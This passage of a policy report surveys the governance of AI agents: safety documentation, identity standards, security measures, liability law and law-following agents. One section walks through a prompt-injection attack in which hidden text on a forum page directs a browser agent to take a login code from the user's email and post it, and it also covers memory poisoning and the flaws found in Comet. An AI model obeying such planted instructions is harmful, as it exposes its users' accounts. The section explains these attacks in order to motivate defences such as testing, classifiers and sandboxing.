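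Safety documents are scarcer still. According to the findings, four agents have their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.) Most other developers shared little about safety. Companies selling agents to businesses mainly documented compliance and data security, and most chat agents relied on documents about the underlying model, which contain little about what the agent does with its tools and memory. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Companies may have run tests they kept private, but customers and regulators cannot rely on those.

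Official work on agent identity has started with a narrower problem than Chan's papers address. In February 2026, NIST proposed a project in a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project would link agents to the users who delegate to them, link actions to the agents that took them, and track where prompts and data came from. These functions correspond to the accountability links and logs in the 2024 proposals. The project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover Sarah's email or the scam calls, although later versions may include such agents.

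The NIST series that includes the October design tenets by Booth and three colleagues covers identity, authentication and authorisation. In the ID proposal's terms, these are how to identify an agent, how to check its ID and what the agent may do. In another post, which draws on public comments on the February draft, NIST describes many of the weaknesses in current practice as decades-old problems in identity systems.

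Even large organisations often lack basic identity and access systems for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that the systems agents rely on are "still maturing". Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

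### How a web page can take over an agent

An agent's ID can be genuine even when an attacker controls the agent. Agents are easier to hijack than simple chatbots because they read more material from strangers, such as web pages, emails and files, and can act on what they read.

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise a forum discussion. An attacker has posted a comment there in white text on a white background, which the user cannot see. It tells AI assistants to open the reader's email, find the latest login code and post it as a reply. The underlying model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and it may mistake the comment for part of its task. If it does, the agent can open the email without a password because it is already logged in. It then posts the code, and the attacker uses it to enter the user's account.

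Security researchers found weaknesses of this kind in Comet in 2025. The browser could treat text on a malicious page as a command, and specially made links could extract data from services connected to it. Comet also worked without pausing for approval, so users had little chance to notice and stop an attack. Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt injection vulnerabilities for two of the five browser agents in their index.

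If an agent reads a poisoned attachment and stores the instructions in memory, it may follow them again in later tasks, even after the user has deleted the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a persistent fault that a system without memory could not have.

The guide's four security examples would help against the forum attack to different degrees. Access control, which limits who may give an agent instructions, would do little, because the user was authorised and the attacker never logged in to the agent. In adversarial robustness testing, the developer attacks the agent before release, for instance by planting hostile comments on a test forum and counting how often the agent follows them. This testing finds only the attacks the testers think of, and customers may learn little from it. For example, HubSpot had an outside company try to break into its agent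 product but published neither the method nor the results.

Rapid response deals with attacks that the tests missed. After seeing a few examples, the developer trains a classifier, a model that checks inputs, to recognise that whole class of attack. If it works, the attacker cannot get through again just by rewording the comment. But somebody has to suffer or discover the first attack, and the developer has to learn about it, which good logs make easier.

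Sandboxing limits the damage when other defences fail, because the isolated agent has few permissions and software checks what enters and leaves the sandbox. In the forum example, a sandbox without access to email would have prevented the theft, but the agent could not have answered email either. Deployers therefore have to allow more access for some tasks, which attackers can exploit. Sandboxing is also a control measure, because it restricts the agent whether an attacker has hijacked it or it is badly aligned. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing documented for nine of the 30 agents.

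### Giving defenders a head start

Access control matters more when the agent itself is the dangerous tool. The guide describes a hypothetical agent, "Zer0", that finds software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Vetted security experts get it first and use it to protect critical infrastructure. After they have had time to write and install patches, a wider group of researchers gets access under strict agreements. The public eventually gets a limited version for education.

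IAPS developed this idea later in 2025 in *Asymmetry by Design*, a report on what it calls differential access. The report describes three approaches for AI with increasingly risky cyber capabilities: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Even the strictest approach would give defenders priority.

Anthropic staged the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, the company withheld it from general release and gave it to selected technology companies and maintainers of critical software through a program called Project Glasswing.

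A head start helps only if defenders use it in time. An agent can find a flaw in minutes, while a hospital may need months to update its equipment. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the model or a competitor releases an equally capable one without restrictions. Whoever chooses the first group also decides whose systems are protected first. Large technology companies are easy to vet and can fix software that many people use, but a small utility or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the help more.

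## Societal integration

Access controls, sandboxes and logs can make harm rarer and easier to trace, but they do not determine who is liable for it. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz give this as one reason for their fifth category, which relies mostly on laws, standards and industry practice. They argue that people have little incentive to take responsibility for an agent's actions if nobody is held accountable for them.

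The guide's other reason is that some effects appear only when agents are widespread. One company that replaces a few clerks with agents changes little, but if most companies do so, wealth and political power may shift. Testing a single agent would not reveal that shift. The guide compares such effects to the harm that social media may have done to mental health. This is only an analogy, because the one paper the guide cites there is about fairness in reinforcement learning.

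### Foreseeability and the people behind the agent

Most lawsuits over accidents rest on negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. The guide argues that this requirement may not work when an agent acts against the intentions of both its user and its developer.

However, harm can be foreseeable without being intended. A driver looking at a phone does not intend to hit a cyclist, but anyone could foresee it. Courts also usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A developer may be unable to predict which server its agent will break into, but since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no developer can easily claim that hacking by agents is unforeseeable. The problem is therefore most serious for new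 kinds of harm.

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, compares AI agents with human ones in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). When people delegate work to someone who knows more than they do and whose interests may differ from theirs, they usually rely on incentives, supervision and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work as well on AI agents, which make decisions that are hard to interpret and act very fast and on a large scale. He proposes liability, visibility and inclusivity as principles for governing them, which the ITU calls pillars.

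The guide adds that the threat of punishment does not inherently deter an agent. Liability therefore has to influence the people and companies behind it. The developer chooses the training and tests, the deployer sets permissions and monitors the agent, and the user gives instructions. A common principle in the economics of law is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. With agents, that may be more than one party, for example when a weakness in the model causes damage only because the deployer granted overly broad permissions.

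### Who should pay in the AdGent case

The guide illustrates liability with AdGent, a fictional advertising agent. A marketing firm uses it to promote a financial company's new product. AdGent picks websites by how much engagement the ads will get, and it places the ads next to extremist content, which damages the financial company's reputation. An investigation finds that the marketing firm gave appropriate guidelines and that the financial company approved only the general strategy. But the developer had not tested the agent adequately, so it has to compensate the financial company.

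A negligence rule could produce this result, but only with facts that the guide leaves out. The guide calls the flaw unforeseen, but the harm was foreseeable, since large advertisers left YouTube in 2017 after their ads appeared beside extremist videos. The financial company would still have to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the flaw.

The marketing firm also receives little blame. It ran the campaign, so it could have blocked certain sites or checked where the ads appeared. If its guidelines did not exclude extremist sites, it is unclear why the investigation found them appropriate. If they did, AdGent was violating them and the firm should have noticed. A court could reasonably assign the firm part of the blame.

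Another obstacle is that US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties with no contract between them. The financial company's contract was presumably with the marketing firm, so it might have to sue that firm rather than the developer. AdGent's licence could then limit what the marketing firm can recover from the developer.

Some proposals would remove these obstacles. A 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would cover reputational injury and bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the full amount from either one, which would then have to recover the other's share. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned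 with risks from advanced AI, would base each party's share on its contribution to the harm. It would also void business-to-business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others.

### How liability changes a developer's decision

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million harm, and that $50,000 of testing would cut the chance to 1%. Testing would reduce the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, from $200,000 to $100,000. That reduction is twice the cost of the testing, so a developer who bears the loss will test, but may skip it if the $50,000 would protect only other people.

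US courts sometimes use the same comparison and find a defendant negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. By this standard, the developer who skipped the tests would be negligent, but one who ran them, leaving a 1% chance of harm, would probably owe nothing if that harm occurred.

Under strict liability, an AI developer must pay for harm its system causes, no matter how careful the developer was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues for this rule in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), because a negligence claim depends on identifying a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. With advanced AI, nobody may know of a precaution that would have worked. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that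 a court would not have thought to require.

One objection is that victims often cannot prove what caused the harm. If the developer in the example expects to pay in only four of ten such cases, testing saves it $40,000, less than the testing costs. Logs and agent IDs can help show what an agent did and who it belonged to, but they may not show whether more testing would have prevented the harm. Lawmakers can make a claim easier to prove. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let a claimant rely on an inferred defect without identifying a specific one, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant still has to connect the agent to the harm.

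Developers may also be unable to pay. If the developer in the example owns only $3 million, it cannot lose more than that, so testing saves it just $30,000 and it will again skip the tests. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if insurers charged less to developers who test. The AI LEAD Act offers victims some protection. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a deployer can ask a court to dismiss the claim against it only if the developer is available and solvent.

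Neither measure would cover a catastrophe too large for any insurer. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $10 million. If it also has a 1 in 10 chance of a small accident with the same cause, adding $100 million in punitive damages for that accident would give the developer the same expected cost. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so $1 million in compensation would be unlikely to support $100 million in punitive damages.

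The objection that liability would discourage development is partly right. Suppose the developer in the first example has run the tests and expects a profit of $80,000. Under strict liability it also expects to pay $100,000 for the remaining risk, so it will not release the agent. That is the right outcome if the profit is the agent's only benefit. But if customers would also gain $60,000 beyond what they pay, the total benefit is $140,000, which exceeds the expected harm, and society is worse off without the agent. Under a negligence rule the developer would release the agent, but the victims would bear the remaining risk.

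Some lawmakers would protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered them a shield from liability if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), notes that immunity could in principle encourage companies to be open about their practices. Fear of lawsuits can discourage openness. But a shield can leave victims without compensation for their losses, and disclosure is a poor substitute.

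### Current law and the bills in Congress

Existing law covers some cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts a US case, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed after a teenager's suicide. California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they took ordinary care, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

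The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But few precedents establish how careful developers must be or whether they or the deployers should pay, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Criminal law also has a gap, because the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Weil warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, but that nobody would be liable under current law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

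Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil courts. He told a Senate hearing that the common law could adapt to agents, though he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley used the same hearing to promote a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment when agents hack systems. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer who never thought to run the $50,000 tests might escape liability.

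Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft published on 2 December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this an "ambitious liability regime". A developer could not avoid this liability by arguing that it never meant its agent to do harm. The Act's effect on AdGent is less certain, because the financial company was a client of the deployer and might not count as a third party.

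The sponsors' outline emphasised other tools, such as safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they may deter a company without compensating anyone. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and none of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026.

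### Commitment devices

A commitment device makes a promise believable by arranging in advance what happens if somebody breaks it. Such devices can help when two agents need to agree within seconds on a deal worth a few hundred dollars, because courts are slow and expensive. The guide's examples include contracts, escrow payments and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically.

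Suppose one agent wants to buy a cleaned-up set of customer records from another for $200. The cleaned records are worth $300 to the buyer and cost the seller $100 to produce, so each side gains $100 from an honest trade. But if the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the $200 and deliver nothing. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can take the records and never pay. Either agent may therefore refuse to go first, even though both would benefit from the trade.

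With escrow, the agents agree on a price, a deadline and a test the finished records must pass, such as having no duplicates or empty fields. The buyer's agent then deposits $200 with a service that neither side controls, and the service confirms the deposit to the seller's agent. The seller's agent does the work and sends the records to the service, which runs the test. If the records pass, the service releases them to the buyer and the money to the seller. If they fail or arrive late, the buyer gets the deposit back. Unlike a rollback, escrow protects both sides before the exchange is complete.

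Escrow works well here because software can count duplicates. Software can't judge the quality of a marketing plan as easily, so a deal for one would need a trusted arbiter. Commitment devices can also make harmful promises believable. Agents that fix prices could each put down a deposit that they lose if they undercut the others, which would make a cartel more stable.

### Broad access and restricted access

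An equitable access scheme would give many people, perhaps everyone, access to agents. The guide argues that if agents do a growing share of valuable work, people who can use them will be able to produce more, and wealth will be less concentrated. The guide cites sources for the category's other three examples but not for this one, and it describes no scheme in operation.

A government could, for instance, give every adult a monthly allowance of agent time. This would help a shopkeeper who could not otherwise afford an agent to do the accounts. It would do less for an accountant who loses clients to such agents, and a company that can pay for ten thousand agents would still have a large advantage. If most of the income from agents goes to their owners, sharing only access to agents will do little to reduce inequality.

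Access control, which the guide puts under security, restricts use to prevent misuse. It can conflict with efforts to broaden access, since a scheme that gave everyone the most capable agents would also give them to criminals. A government could avoid much of the conflict by offering everyone an ordinary assistant and reserving advanced hacking abilities for vetted defenders.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require certain large platforms to give access to authorised agents from other companies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, and users could switch agents without losing access to certain platforms (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The Act could stop a dominant online shop from admitting only its own agent, but it would not help people who cannot afford an agent.

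### Agents that follow the law

A law-following agent refuses to break the law even when its principal tells it to. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that developers should build agents this way for high-stakes uses, above all in government. An official who wants to spy illegally on opponents currently needs staff who will do it, and some may refuse or report the order. Agents loyal only to the official would remove that check.

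O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents and have the agents comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier proposals tended to translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language.

Placing law-following agents under societal integration fits the guide's scheme of sorting measures by outcome, even though developers would use alignment techniques to build them. Alignment, as the guide uses the term, serves the principal, but a law-following agent must sometimes refuse its principal's instructions. The purpose is to make agents answer to democratically enacted laws as well as to the people who make and use them.

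It is often unclear which country's law an agent should follow. A user in Germany might use an American company's agent, running on a server in Ireland, to contact somebody in Brazil. One country may forbid what another requires, and some governments outlaw criticism of themselves. Requiring agents to follow only core laws, such as those against violence, theft and fraud, avoids many of these conflicts, but it leaves out much of the regulation that companies might use agents to evade.

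Even within one country, lawyers disagree about what the law requires, so an agent that refused whenever it had a doubt would be of little use. But an agent that accepted any plausible argument would exploit loopholes. As a sensible compromise, the agent could go ahead when a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse, and otherwise ask a person. That person should not always be the agent's principal, because an official who wants to spy on opponents, for example, would approve the request.
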